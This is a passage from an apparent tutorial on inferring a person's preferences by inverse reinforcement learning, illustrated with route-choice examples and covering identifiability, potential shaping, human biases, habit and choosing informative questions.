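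The program also looks for places that nobody is allowed to enter. It tries removing a place that no path visited, and keeps the removal if this makes the observed paths sufficiently more probable. Removing a place can raise their probability because it leaves fewer alternative paths.

Shah and colleagues tested the program on 20 simulated paths across a small grid, half from a type that preferred grass and half from one that preferred rocks. The program recovered both preferences and identified the water squares that neither type could enter. But it also marked some ordinary squares as forbidden because no path had crossed them. A similar error on a road map would mark a street as closed because few people used it.

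The evidence that two types are better than one is weak, even though the simulation contained two. Over 50 repetitions, the average log-likelihood per path was −203.70 with two types and −203.73 with one. The researchers call the improvement statistically significant, but for 20 paths, the second type makes the data only about twice as probable while adding another set of weights. The user must also choose the number of types in advance. Shah and colleagues warn that with too few types, the program may merge different people into one distorted set of weights, and with too many, it may split one kind of person into two.

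## Checking which weights behaviour cannot tell apart

With enough trips between A, B and C, the robot can estimate λ to any precision, but on some maps no number of trips is enough, even with a perfectly accurate model of the person.

If the speed on every road in a town is 30 km/h, each kilometre takes two minutes. The shortest route is also the fastest, and someone who chooses perfectly takes it whatever their λ. The robot can't learn the weights from mistakes either. With a distance weight u and a time weight v, a route of d kilometres has a weighted total of (u + 2v)d, so the choices depend only on u + 2v. Three people with weights (u, v) of (2, 1), (4, 0) and (0, 2) would therefore take any given route in this town with the same probability, even though the first would accept two extra minutes to save a kilometre, the second cares only about distance, and the third cares only about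 time.

### Comparing the differences between routes

To check for this problem, the robot can pick one route on each trip as a reference and list how the others differ from it. With B as the reference, route A is 2 km shorter and 8 minutes slower, and C is 4 km longer and 4 minutes faster. Neither difference is a multiple of the other, so the differences vary in two directions, which is enough to find two weights. In the town with one speed, every difference is a multiple of one kilometre and two minutes.

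Each independent difference gives the robot one equation. Suppose the motorway is closed, and over many trips the person takes B 88 per cent of the time and A 12 per cent. Under the logit model, the logarithm of the odds is β times the difference in cost, so β(8 − 2λ) = 2. Several pairs of values satisfy this equation, including λ = 0 with β = 0.25, λ = 2 with β = 0.5, and λ = 3 with β = 1. When the motorway reopens, the odds of B over C give a second equation, β(4λ − 4) = 2, and only λ = 2 with β = 0.5 satisfies both.

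Three routes can't determine three weights, because they provide only two differences. Suppose again that A has ten traffic lights, B has four and C has none. One person has weights of 2 per kilometre, 1 per minute and 3 per light. Another has weights of 1, 3 and 0.

| Route | Cost to the first person | Cost to the second person |
|---|---|---|
| A | 66 | 78 |
| B | 44 | 56 |
| C | 36 | 48 |

Every route's weighted total is 12 higher for the second person, so the two people behave identically. Yet the first would accept two extra minutes to save a kilometre and three to avoid a light, while the second would accept 20 seconds to save a kilometre and no extra time to avoid a light.

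Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour (2026), in *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, prove a general version of this check for logit choices and fixed objectives with linear weights. Two sets of weights produce the same behaviour exactly when their difference lies in the kernel of the Hessian, a matrix that measures how sharply the fit worsens as the weights change. The kernel contains the directions in which the fit doesn't worsen at all. On a road map with a fixed starting point, the Hessian is proportional to the covariance matrix of the route totals, so the robot looks for combinations of objectives that have the same total on every route. The kernel doesn't depend on the person's weights, so the robot can run the check before seeing the person make any trips.

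A map can pass the check and still be nearly useless for estimating λ. Suppose the three routes are 6 km and 12 minutes, 7 km and 14 minutes, and 8 km and 15 minutes. The third is slightly faster per kilometre than the others, so the differences between routes vary in two directions. But a person with λ = 2 and β = 0.5 would have to make about 40,000 trips before the robot could estimate λ as precisely as it can from 20 trips between A, B and C. The robot should therefore check how much the routes vary in each direction, as well as how many directions there are.

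### Potential shaping

The ambiguity is much larger if the robot gives every road its own cost instead of computing costs from a few objectives. For example, suppose a map has a start S, a junction M and a goal G, with one route through M and another directly from S to G. Potential shaping gives each place any number φ, called its potential, and adds φ(start of the road) − φ(end of the road) to the cost of each road. With φ = 2 at S, 7 at M and 0 at G, the costs change as follows.

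| Road | Original cost | Amount added | New cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| S to M | 6 | 2 − 7 = −5 | 1 |
| M to G | 10 | 7 − 0 = 7 | 17 |
| S to G | 20 | 2 − 0 = 2 | 22 |

The route through M now totals 18 instead of 16, and the direct route totals 22 instead of 20. Both have risen by 2, because the potential of M cancels and leaves only φ(S) − φ(G). The same cancellation happens however many junctions a route has. So we cannot tell from any record of trips from S to G whether the person finds the two roads through M about equally tolerable or much prefers the first.

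Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL*, sets out when this is the only ambiguity. The person must choose by the logit rule, with noise of a known scale. The robot must know the probability of every action in every place, where each action leads, and the discount factor γ. Two bounded reward functions r₁ and r₂ then produce the same behaviour if and only if there is a bounded potential Φ such that

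r₁(s, a) − r₂(s, a) = Φ(s) − γ E[Φ(s′)]

for every place s and action a, where E[Φ(s′)] is the average potential of the next place. Kang proves the "if" part. Shaping raises the long-run value of every action at s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the odds between actions don't change. For the "only if" part, Kang relies on Magnac and Thesmar, who worked on economic models of repeated choice in 2002, and on Cao and colleagues, who gave the result for IRL in 2021. The logit assumption matters here. If the person never makes mistakes, the robot sees only which action is best, and many more reward functions fit.

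### Ways to remove the potential

One solution is to assume that the reward depends only on the place and not on the action. According to Kang, this identifies the reward up to a constant only if constant potentials are the only ones that make Φ(s) − γE[Φ(s′)] the same for every action at each place s. When each action leads to a known place, such a potential must have the same value at all the places that can follow s. Identifying the reward therefore requires that links between places that can follow the same place connect the whole map.

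Road maps fail this condition. In the recursive logit model, each road is a "place" and choosing the next road is an action. Roads that leave different junctions never follow the same road, so nothing links their potentials, and each junction can still have its own potential. Adversarial IRL, which is designed to learn the reward and the potential separately, has the same problem. Kang shows that its guarantee requires the same connections, as well as rewards that depend only on the place, actions whose outcomes are certain, and training that reaches an exact optimum.

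Economists usually assume instead that they know the reward of one action, called the anchor action, in every place. In a well-known model of when to replace bus engines, the anchor is replacing the engine. Kang shows that knowing the anchor's rewards identifies all the others. On the three-place map, suppose the robot knows that the direct road costs 20 and the road from M to G costs 10. If β is 0.5 and the odds of going through M are about 7.4 to 1, the route through M must cost 16, which is 4 less than the direct road. The road from S to M therefore costs 6.

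Kang calls the anchor a normalisation rather than a restriction, because it doesn't limit which preferences the model can represent. But a wrong anchor makes the inferred costs wrong. If the robot believed that the direct road cost 22, it would conclude that the road from S to M cost 8, and it could not detect the error from the person's trips.

### Using a short list of objectives

Allowing only a few measured objectives removes most of the robot's ambiguity, because a potential can go undetected only if some combination of the objectives reproduces it on every road. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour prove that these combinations are exactly the directions in the kernel of the Hessian. With two objectives there are at most two independent directions of this kind, but when every road has its own cost there is one for nearly every junction.

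Some maps do have such a combination. On the grid of ten blocks by ten, every route that never heads away from the destination is 20 blocks long. On these routes, distance is a potential difference, where φ is the distance still to go. If the person considers only these routes, the robot learns nothing about the distance weight, but it can still learn how the person trades travel time against traffic lights.

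A short list might omit something the person cares about. Suppose the robot leaves traffic lights off the list and observes the first person from the earlier table, whose weights are 2, 1 and 3. The weights that fit this person's choices between A, B and C are then 1 per kilometre and 3 per minute. The robot would report that the person would accept 20 extra seconds to save a kilometre, when the true figure is two minutes. The fit would be perfect, and observing more trips between the same places wouldn't change it. Leaving out the lights amounts to assuming that their weight is zero, which removes the ambiguity but gives the wrong weights for this person.

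### New destinations, maps and drivers

A new destination helps if it adds a difference in a new direction. Suppose the two people who differed over traffic lights must choose between a 5 km road that takes 15 minutes and a 7 km road that takes 12 minutes, with the same number of lights on each. The longer road is worse by 1 under the first person's weights but better by 7 under the second person's, so the robot can tell them apart after a few trips.

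If every road has its own unknown cost, new destinations help less. They let the robot see the person use or avoid more roads, but they can't remove the ambiguity from potential shaping, which changes the cost of every route from S to a new destination X by the same amount, φ(S) − φ(X).

A new map can help even if it has the same defect as the old one. Suppose every road in a second town has a speed of 60 km/h, so that a kilometre takes one minute. Choices there depend on u + v, while choices in the first town depend on u + 2v. The two sets of choices together determine both weights, if the person chooses equally carefully in both towns. This works only because the person makes mistakes, since someone who always took the shortest route in both towns would reveal nothing about λ.

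*Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) describes the general method. Each piece of evidence, such as a demonstration or a comparison between two paths, has a feasible set, which contains all the reward functions that fit it. The evidence may come from different environments. The robot keeps the rewards that lie in every feasible set, so new evidence can only shrink the set of remaining rewards.

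Other people's trips help only if those people share the same weights. Drivers for one delivery company might, but some will be better at choosing routes than others. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) shows how to combine trips from several drivers when none of them is perfect. For this, the robot needs an upper limit on how much worse each driver's behaviour is than the best possible.

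Suppose the company's true λ is 1.5, so B is the best route with a cost of 28 minutes. The robot sees three drivers:

| Route taken | Most it can exceed the best cost | Limit on λ |
|---|---|---|
| B | 1 min | 0.75 to 4.5 |
| C | 3 min | at most 1.75 |
| A | 5 min | at least 1.5 |

Together they put λ between 1.5 and 1.75. If a perfect driver had taken B, λ could have been anywhere from 1 to 4. The worst driver here, who took A, is informative because the limit is tight. At λ = 1.5, A is exactly 5 minutes worse than B. If the limit had been 10 minutes, we would have learned much less from this driver's choice.

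Kim and colleagues measure success by a gap, which is how much worse the truly best behaviour could look under any reward that remains. After the first two drivers the gap is 1 minute, because B costs 1 minute more than C at λ = 0.75. After the third it is zero. They prove two bounds on the gap:

- It is small if a mixture of the drivers' behaviour comes close to the best behaviour and the limits for those drivers are small.
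- It is also small, even if no driver comes close to the best, when the drivers' limits have little slack and between them rule out every reward that would make the best behaviour look bad. A finite number of drivers can be enough.

Neither result identifies the weights. A gap of zero means that the best behaviour is optimal under every remaining reward, and a reward that is the same everywhere always remains. The researchers therefore select, from those that remain, the reward under which the drivers most outperform a poor baseline.

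They tested the method on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals that each led to another square. In the harder test, each simulated traveller knew about only one portal and ignored the rest. The researchers measured how far the truly best behaviour was from optimal under the inferred reward. As the number of travellers rose from 1 to 20, this gap fell from 0.389 to 0.043, while for a maximum entropy method it barely changed, from 0.564 to 0.550. When most travellers ignore a portal, maximum entropy tends to infer that they dislike it. The researchers fixed that method's noise setting instead of fitting it, so tuning might have improved its results.

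The method's main weakness is that it needs correct limits. If the robot assumed that the driver on C was at most half a minute worse than the best, it would conclude that λ was at most 1.125 and rule out the true value. Kim and colleagues suggest starting with loose limits and tightening them while checking how well the result performs, but acknowledge that better ways of choosing them are still needed.

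### Planning for the worst remaining weights

When the robot can't get more evidence, it can calculate each possible plan's largest loss under any reward in the feasible set, then choose the plan for which this loss is smallest. Lazzati and Metelli propose this method, objecting that most others pick an arbitrary reward from the set and plan as if it were true, without estimating the possible loss.

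Suppose the robot has seen one perfect choice of B, which leaves λ between 1 and 4. It must now choose a route for the person on two new trips.

| Trip | Route the robot picks | Largest loss | λ at which it occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 5 km, 15 min | 1 min | 1 |
| First | 7 km, 12 min | 5 min | 4 |
| Second | 10 km, 25 min | 6 min | 1 |
| Second | 14 km, 15 min | 6 min | 4 |

On the first trip, the robot should take the shorter road, which can be at most a minute worse than the other. If it had happened to pick λ = 1 from the range, it would have taken the longer road and risked losing 5 minutes. On the second trip, either road could be 6 minutes worse than the other. Lazzati and Metelli call this smallest worst-case loss the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. (If the robot tossed a coin, its worst expected loss would be 3 minutes, but its actual loss could still be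 6.) The robot can use this number to decide whether it needs to learn more before planning.

The researchers' algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles the narrower task of estimating how strongly someone prefers one way of behaving to another. The best estimate is the midpoint between the smallest and largest values that fit the evidence, which limits the error to half the distance between them. The researchers prove that Rob-ReL gets close to this estimate with a reasonable amount of data and computing time, provided that at least one reward satisfies all the evidence with some margin. The proof doesn't cover planning.

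In a single simulated example, a person assigns values to three kinds of object on a road. The true strength of preference was 0.39, and six pieces of evidence were consistent with any value from −0.62 to 1.02. Rob-ReL estimated 0.2, with a guaranteed error of at most 0.82. The guarantee holds, but it is too weak to show which behaviour the person prefers.

Lazzati and Metelli also point out that when the task is to output a reward, the robust choice may lie outside the feasible set. Such a reward could be a sensible compromise, but it would explain the person's choices poorly because it contradicts some of them.

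### When the ambiguity matters

The robot can ignore the ambiguity if all the remaining weights lead to the same decision. Lazzati and Metelli credit earlier work with this idea, but object that the condition is often hard to check and that any disagreement counts as a failure, however small its consequences. The check is easy for routes with a short list of objectives. The robot can predict choices on a new trip if the differences between that trip's routes are combinations of differences it has already observed.

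In the town where every road has a speed of 30 km/h, the robot can therefore plan any trip for the three people from the start of this section, even though it can't tell them apart. It can't do this on the map with A, B and C, because the person with weights of 2 and 1 takes B, the one who cares only about distance takes A, and the one who cares only about time takes C.

With a separate cost for each road, the robot can plan between any two places on the old map, even if some roads close, because potential shaping changes the cost of every remaining route between them by the same amount. But it can choose the wrong route when a new road opens and that road's cost comes from another source. Suppose the robot has learned the shaped costs on the three-place map, and the city builds a second direct road from S to G with a known cost of 17. The person would still go through M, at a true cost of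 16, but the robot's learned costs for that route add up to 18, so it would take the new road.

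## Checking the assumptions about the person

So far, the robot has assumed that the person knew about all three routes, knew the correct distance and travel time for each, and cared only about distance and time. If any of these assumptions is false, the range for λ changes even though the person still takes B.

Suppose the person has never heard of route C, the motorway. They compared B only with A, so λ can be anything from 0 to 4 instead of 1 to 4. The range is also 0 to 4 if the person knows the motorway but finds it stressful, and the stress counts as 4 extra minutes for them. The comparison with C is then 16 + 8λ ≤ 16 + 12λ, which holds for any λ that isn't negative. Someone who believed that B took 13 minutes instead of 16 would have made these comparisons:

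13 + 8λ ≤ 24 + 6λ, so λ ≤ 5.5 (against A)

13 + 8λ ≤ 12 + 12λ, so λ ≥ 0.25 (against C)

More trips don't correct such errors but do make the robot more confident in a wrong estimate. The table shows what the robot would infer from an unlimited record of trips by someone with λ = 2 and β = 0.5. The robot fits both weights using the logit model and the correct distances and times for all three routes.

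| What the robot doesn't know about the person | Inferred λ | Inferred β |
|---|---|---|
| Thinks every route takes 5 minutes longer than it does | 2 | 0.5 |
| Thinks every route takes 25% longer than it does | 1.6 | 0.63 |
| Thinks B takes 13 minutes | 2 | 0.88 |
| Finds C stressful, at a cost of 4 minutes | 2.5 | 0.67 |
| Thinks A takes 20 minutes | 4 | 0.17 |
| Has never heard of C | approaches 4 | grows without limit |

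Adding five minutes to every route is harmless because the differences between routes stay the same. A person who overestimates every travel time by 25 per cent would accept what they believe is two minutes but is actually 1.6. The false belief about B leaves λ at 2 only because A and C happen to be equally good for this person. B's advantage over both grows by the same amount, and the robot wrongly infers that the person is choosing more carefully.

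The last two errors double the robot's estimate of λ. Someone who has never heard of C never takes it, even by mistake, though they sometimes take A. The robot can fit this behavior only with a very high β and a λ just below 4, where A is almost as good as B and C is far worse.

In every row, the fitted model reproduces how often the person takes each route, either exactly or (for the unknown motorway) as closely as one likes. The robot therefore cannot tell from a good fit on these three routes whether its assumptions about the person are wrong.

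### How people really choose routes

These mistakes would matter less if drivers nearly always took the fastest or shortest route. Zhu and Levinson (2015), in *Do People Use the Shortest Path?*, checked this with GPS devices in commuters' cars in Minneapolis–St Paul. They analysed 25,157 trips by 143 people and estimated travel times from the speeds of the same cars.

| | All trips | Commutes |
|---|---|---|
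| Exactly the fastest route | 34% | 13.5% |
| Within 10% of the fastest route | 40% | 21.7% |

The figure for all trips is higher because many short trips have only one sensible route. Nobody took the shortest route unless it was also the fastest.

About half of the drivers' trips took less than 30 seconds longer than the fastest route, and almost 90 per cent took less than five minutes longer. Few people could notice a difference of 30 seconds, so many of these drivers may have believed they were on the fastest route. A difference of five minutes is harder to overlook, since the average commute in the area takes 24 minutes.

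Drivers may have taken some of the longer detours for reasons unrelated to the route. Zhu and Levinson counted a stop of less than five minutes as part of the trip, so they couldn't rule out detours to drop off a child. They also recruited people whose commute was likely to change when a bridge reopened, some of whom may still have been trying out routes. According to *Exploring Factors that Influence Connected Drivers* (2019), GPS studies like this one don't record which route a driver intended to take, or whether the driver began by following a navigation system. Barth and Jepsen add that drivers sometimes change their destination on the way.

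Other studies found similar results. *Searching for empirical evidence on traffic equilibrium* reports that about 28 per cent of paths matched the fastest route exactly, and about 38 per cent matched it with a tolerance of 10 per cent. In *Understanding individual routing behaviour*, Lima, Stanojevic and colleagues (2016) followed 526 private cars in four European cities for 18 months and compared the routes drivers used on repeated trips with up to three suggestions from an online routing service. The driver's favourite route differed from the first suggestion in about 53 per cent of cases. For about 34 per cent of repeated trips, none of the driver's routes matched any of the suggestions. Lima and colleagues stress that these suggestions are the best only according to the service's own traffic estimates.

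These results are strong evidence against the idea that drivers minimise only travel time and have perfect information. They don't rule out that drivers minimise a weighted sum of several objectives, and they can't show how many drivers had other priorities and how many were wrong about the travel times.

Zhu and Levinson also showed how hard it is to guess which routes a person has considered. They tested standard methods of listing candidate routes on 657 trips to work, on which drivers had used 249 distinct routes. Five simple criteria, such as least time, least distance and most motorway driving, together reproduced 9 per cent of these routes exactly, and 37 per cent when an 80 per cent overlap counted as a match. The best methods, which varied the travel times at random and repeated the search up to 192 times, reproduced at most 15 per cent exactly and 63 per cent with an 80 per cent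 overlap.

*Modeling E-Bike Route Choice in Washington, DC* (2026) instead lists the routes that riders took between the same two places and adds the shortest route. This list is meant to better reflect which routes people know about. It probably does, but a rider may not know a route that other people use. The list can also omit a route that everybody knows and rejects, and then the robot loses useful evidence.

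### What people report, and which way they walk

People's stated priorities don't match the Minneapolis drivers' behaviour very well. *HappyRouting* (Bethge, Kosch and colleagues, 2024) cites a ranking of route criteria by Golledge, which puts shortest distance first and least time second, then fewest turns and most scenic. It also cites a web survey by Pfleging and colleagues, in which the most important factors were the fastest route and the least stressful one. The Minneapolis drivers, by contrast, never took the shortest route for its own sake.

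Bethge and colleagues built a navigation system that looks for roads likely to make the driver happy, and tested it with 13 people. The happier routes took 25% longer on average than the fastest ones, but the participants perceived them as shorter. The study was small, but it suggests that a pleasant road can change a driver's beliefs about the length of a trip as well as satisfy a preference. A robot that compared only the actual travel times would attribute the driver's choice of the slower route entirely to preference.

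Pedestrians seem to choose paths by a rule that neither distance nor time can represent. In *Vector-based Pedestrian Navigation in Cities*, Bongiorno, Zhou and colleagues (2021) studied more than half a million walks by 14,380 people in Boston and San Francisco. People tended to take different paths when the start and destination swapped places. Random errors about the length of each street can't explain this, because a street is equally long in both directions.

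The researchers proposed that people prefer streets that point towards their destination. In their model, the cost of a path is

sum over streets of |θ| × l

where l is the length of the street and θ is the angle between the street and the straight line to the destination. (The full model also adds random error.) In one example, a pedestrian took a path of 938 metres although one of 935 metres was available. Their path scored 400 on this measure and the shorter one scored 516, so the model prefers the path the person took.

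The direction model gave a higher probability than the distance model did to 68 per cent of walks between places 150 metres apart, but to only 53 per cent at 1 km. Bongiorno and colleagues suggest that people rely more on distance as walks get longer, because the physical effort matters more. Their models leave out hills, which could also make someone walk back a different way, especially in San Francisco. But the results were similar in Boston, which has a very different street layout.

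If drivers do something similar, a robot could easily misread them. Suppose someone drives to work along A and home along B because each route starts in the right direction. If the robot assumes the driver chooses perfectly, the choice of A implies that λ is at least 4, and the choice of B implies that it is at most 4. The robot would infer that λ is exactly 4, although the driver's reason for taking different routes had nothing to do with distance or time.

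### False beliefs or unusual preferences

*A Decision-Focused Neural Optimization Framework for Personalized Route Reproduction from Vehicle Trajectories* (2026) explains drivers' detours by their beliefs about travel times. One driver took a 12.6-minute route when the fastest took 11.5 minutes. The model infers that this driver thought the chosen route took 17.7 minutes and the fastest one 25.9, with much of the difference coming from a section where traffic weaves between lanes.

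The vehicle's track also fits a simpler explanation. The driver may have known both travel times exactly and taken the 12.6-minute route because they were willing to travel a little over a minute longer to avoid the weaving traffic.

In *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue that observation alone can never settle whether the assumptions about a person are correct. They describe a person by a reward function R, which represents what the person wants, and a planner p, which turns R into behaviour and contains all the person's biases and false beliefs. A robot observing the person can't see R or p. Even if it knows exactly what the person would do in every situation, it knows only the result, p(R).

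Every reward function is compatible with every pattern of behaviour, because for any behaviour, one possible planner ignores the reward function and always produces that behaviour. So a driver who takes route B may want anything.

The usual remedy in machine learning is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that writes out the explanation, and argue that this doesn't help:

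1. Applying the planner to the reward function gives the behaviour, and this step needs very little code. So no explanation can be much simpler than the behaviour itself.
2. A short piece of code can also turn the behaviour into an absurd explanation of itself.
3. Some absurd explanations are therefore about as simple as an explanation can be.

For a driver who always takes the route with the lowest t + 2d, the absurd explanations include these:

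| What the driver wants | How the driver chooses |
|---|---|
| Nothing | Takes these routes whatever they want |
| To make exactly the turns they make | Takes the turn with the highest immediate reward |
| To avoid making exactly the turns they make | Takes the turn with the lowest immediate reward |
| The highest possible t + 2d | Always picks the route they like least |

The last explanation reverses both the preferences and the planner of the sensible one, so it is about as simple. The robot also can't rule it out by observing trips to new destinations, because under both explanations the driver would take the route with the lowest t + 2d on every map. This ambiguity is therefore harder to resolve than many of those between weights, which the robot can remove by observing the person elsewhere.

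### How much the argument proves

The claims about simplicity are less secure than the first proof. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible explanation is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge this and call their results semi-formal.

They also claim that some absurd explanations are simpler than the sensible one. This is plausible for a real person with many complicated biases, but not for the driver in the table. "Choose the lowest t + 2d" is already a short program, and the absurd explanations need something equivalent to reproduce the driver's behaviour, so at best they are as simple as the sensible one. That is still enough for the main conclusion, because the robot can't use simplicity to choose between them.

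In practice, no robot considers every possible reward function and planner. The robot in the route example allows only positive weights on a short list of objectives, and assumes the person is more likely to take routes with lower costs. These restrictions exclude all four explanations in the table. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that such restrictions are normative assumptions, which the robot's designer has to supply because they don't follow from observation. They point out that people often agree about when someone is being irrational, so people must share some of these assumptions.

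Cases are harder when both explanations are reasonable. Suppose a driver with λ = 3 always takes A. They may think A takes 20 minutes when it takes 24, or they may know the true time and enjoy the town centre enough to offset the four minutes.

| Explanation | True cost of A | True cost of B | Route the robot should choose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thinks A takes 20 minutes | 42 min | 40 min | B |
| Enjoys the town centre | 38 min | 40 min | A |

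Whichever route the robot chooses, the driver loses two minutes if the robot's explanation is wrong. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general result by Everitt and colleagues that, whatever the robot does, its regret under some reward function is at least half of the largest regret possible.

The robot could show this driver an accurate travel time for A. A driver with a false belief should then switch to B, while one who enjoys the town centre should stay with A. If the driver switches, a sceptic could still insist that they stopped enjoying the town centre when they read the travel time. Hardly anyone would accept this explanation, but only a shared assumption about people rules it out.

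### Learning a person's biases

Several researchers have tried to infer biases along with preferences. Armstrong and Mindermann describe 2015 work by Evans and colleagues that looks for specific biases, such as planning only a short way ahead or undervaluing later rewards. A later method learns the planner itself, assuming either that the person is close to the noisily rational model or that the robot can learn the planner from labelled examples.

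The routes show how such examples could help. Suppose the robot already knows that a driver has λ = 2 and then sees them take A and B equally often. The two routes must seem equally good to the driver, so 12 plus the time they believe A takes must equal 32, which means they think A takes 20 minutes. The robot can use this on later trips through the town centre. These methods show that a modest assumption about the person can be enough to make progress, but they don't refute Armstrong and Mindermann, because each still starts from such an assumption.

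A robot that knows about a person's bias can sometimes learn more from that person than from a perfectly rational one. Suppose one driver has λ = 1.5 and another has λ = 3. If both know the true times, both take B, so the robot can't tell them apart. If both think that A takes 20 minutes, the driver with λ = 3 takes A and the other still takes B. A robot that knows about this belief can distinguish them, and can narrow the range of λ for the driver on B from between 1 and 4 to between 1 and 2. A robot that doesn't know about it would wrongly infer that the driver on A has a λ of at least 4.

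In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) found both effects in simulations. They used simulated people because nobody knows a real person's true reward function. They simulated eight kinds of irrationality, including random error, optimism, short-sightedness and an exaggerated sense of control, each at various strengths. In the first test, the simulated people acted in 20 small random problems with ten places each, and the robot had to work out which of 64 reward functions each person had.

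For seven of the eight kinds of bias, at least one strength of the bias let the robot learn more from 30 steps of behaviour than it learned from a perfectly rational person. The exception was a distorted perception of gains and losses. Many other strengths made inference worse. The robot was also given the exact form and strength of the bias, which it would never have for a real person.

When the robot instead treated a systematically biased person as noisy, it could do worse than if it had ignored the behaviour and kept its prior. Chan and colleagues also found evidence that a robot does better when it assumes the right kind of bias at the wrong strength than when it uses the noisy model. So it is useful for the robot to know what kind of mistakes the driver makes, even if it can't measure them precisely.

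### Noticing a missing objective

The robot can detect a missing objective more easily by comparing different trips. In the earlier example, the person dislikes traffic lights, and the robot can explain their choices between A, B and C perfectly even though it doesn't count lights.

The explanation fails on the trip with a 5 km road and a faster 7 km road that have equally many lights. The robot's weights give the shorter road a probability of about 1 in 1,100, but the person takes it 73 per cent of the time. The robot should suspect that its list of objectives is incomplete instead of just adjusting the weights. It can't be sure, because a false belief about one of the roads could produce the same mismatch. It could ask the person, but it would need some idea of what to ask about.

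*Contrastive Learning from Exploratory Actions* (Dennler, Nikolaidis and Matarić, 2025) offers one way to discover what people care about without naming it beforehand. In the study, 25 people customised the signals used by a robot that finds lost objects, choosing from thousands of videos, sounds and head movements. The program recorded which options each person tried and which they ignored.

It then learned to describe each option by a list of numbers, called features, so that options from the same group had similar features. For two options from one group and one from the other, the program reduces the quantity

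max(distance within the group − distance between the groups + α, 0)

where α is the margin by which the option from the other group should be further away. If the two distances are 4 and 3 and the margin is 1, the result is 2, so the program changes the features until the two similar options are closer together.

The researchers tested the features on 42 new people who ranked signals by preference. Features from this method captured more of what mattered to people than features learned from the signals alone, and learning each person's preferences took fewer questions.

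The same idea could work for routes. If someone planning a drive keeps opening riverside routes and ignoring the rest, the program could learn a feature that separates the two groups. But Dennler and colleagues didn't test routes, and people may open a route out of curiosity without wanting to drive it. The program would also have to identify what the feature represents before it could report how many extra minutes the person would accept to drive by the river.

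### Habit, variety and constraint

Even with the right objectives and beliefs, λ may not be a preference. Hawkins and Armantalab (2026), in *Why Do We Need Travel Behavior Theory in the Age of AI?*, argue that people pursue several goals at once, which are hard to put on a common scale. One alternative they describe is to pursue one goal and treat the others as limits. A limit on distance, for example, could explain the choice of D. Their paper is a discussion with no new data, and they acknowledge that few studies have tested these ideas.

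They also describe a proposal by Swait and Marley that people vary their choices on purpose. Suppose a driver chooses what share of trips to make on each route, and wants a low average cost but also an even spread. If entropy measures the evenness, the driver minimises

average cost − (1/β) × entropy

and the best shares follow the logit formula exactly. The driver who took A twice, B 16 times and C twice may therefore have made four mistakes or may have wanted a change four times. At λ = 2, a robot that always took B would save the careless driver 0.8 minutes per trip on average, but it would deprive the other driver of variety that was worth more than those 0.8 minutes.

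Habit can imitate a preference even more completely. In another version of the model, the driver wants to stay close to past behaviour instead of spreading trips evenly. If a standard measure of the difference between two distributions, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, replaces the entropy term, the rule becomes

P(route) is proportional to past share × exp(−β × cost)

If this driver's past shares were already 10, 80 and 10 per cent, setting both weights to zero would fit the 20 trips perfectly. The robot would then have inferred a trade-off of two minutes per kilometre from someone who was only repeating old behaviour.

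Lima and colleagues' data suggest this could be common. Drivers used only one route for about a third of their repeated trips, and one route tended to dominate when they had made the same journey more than 20 times. Either a habit or a settled preference could produce this pattern. Hawkins and Armantalab give the example of someone who chose the fastest way to work years ago and still takes it after traffic has made it slower. They add that such a person may still have a goal, which is to avoid the effort of looking for a new route.

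A change in road conditions can help reveal a habit. If roadworks increase the travel time on B from 16 to 25 minutes, A is both shorter and faster, and no positive λ explains choosing B again. A driver who keeps taking it may be acting from habit, or may not have heard about the roadworks.

Constraints cause a similar problem. Suppose three drivers would all accept an extra half minute to save a kilometre, and all take B rather than the motorway route, C. One has never heard of the motorway, another has a licence that doesn't allow driving on it, and the third finds it stressful enough to accept four extra minutes to avoid it. Telling the first driver about the motorway, or giving the second a full licence, would lead that driver to take C and be better off by the equivalent of two minutes. The third would stay on B, because with distance and stress converted to minutes, C comes to 22 and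 B to 20. A robot that assumed all three were free to take the motorway and had nothing against it would infer that each would accept at least a minute to save a kilometre, at least twice the true figure.

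## Asking questions that narrow the range

After one drive along B, λ could be anything from 1 to 4 minutes per kilometre. The robot could wait for a more revealing trip, or it could ask. Suppose it offers the person a choice between route E, which is 5 km long and takes 15 minutes, and route F, which is 7 km long and takes 11 minutes. The two cost the same when

15 + 5λ = 11 + 7λ

which gives λ = 2. If the person makes no mistakes, choosing E leaves a range of 2 to 4, and choosing F leaves 1 to 2.

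If F took 14 minutes instead of 11, the two routes would tie at λ = 0.5. Everyone with a λ between 1 and 4 would take E, so the robot would learn nothing by asking. A question can narrow the range only if its two routes tie at a λ inside the range. To cut the range in half, the robot should offer a version of F that takes 10 minutes, which ties with E at 2.5. Four perfect answers to such halving questions would shrink the range from 3 minutes per kilometre to less than 0.2.

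But people make mistakes, mostly when two routes are nearly equal. For a person with λ = 2.1, E is better than the 11-minute F by only 0.2 minutes. With β = 0.5, they would choose E about 52 per cent of the time, so a robot that treated the answer as a strict limit would rule out the true value almost half the time. Updating the robot's beliefs with Bayes' rule is safer. The robot's mean estimate was 2.45 after the drive along B. An answer of E raises it to about 3.0, and an answer of F lowers it to about 1.7.

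### Informative questions and easy ones

A useful question is one where the robot can't predict the answer but the person finds it easy to give. Information gain measures both:

information gain = uncertainty about the answer − average uncertainty about the answer if λ were known

The unit is the bit, the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The table uses the robot's beliefs after the drive along B, with β = 0.5.

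| Question | λ at which the routes tie | Information gain |
|---|---|---|
| 5 km, 15 min or 7 km, 14 min | 0.5 | 0.12 bits |
| 5 km, 15 min or 7 km, 11 min (E or F) | 2 | 0.20 bits |
| 5 km, 15 min or 5.1 km, 14.8 min | 2 | 0.001 bits |
| 15 km, 45 min or 25 km, 25 min | 2 | 0.67 bits |

The first question has some value here because the person may have chosen B by mistake, so λ may lie outside the range. The third is useless because its routes are so similar that anybody would choose between them almost at random, even though they tie at the same λ as E and F.

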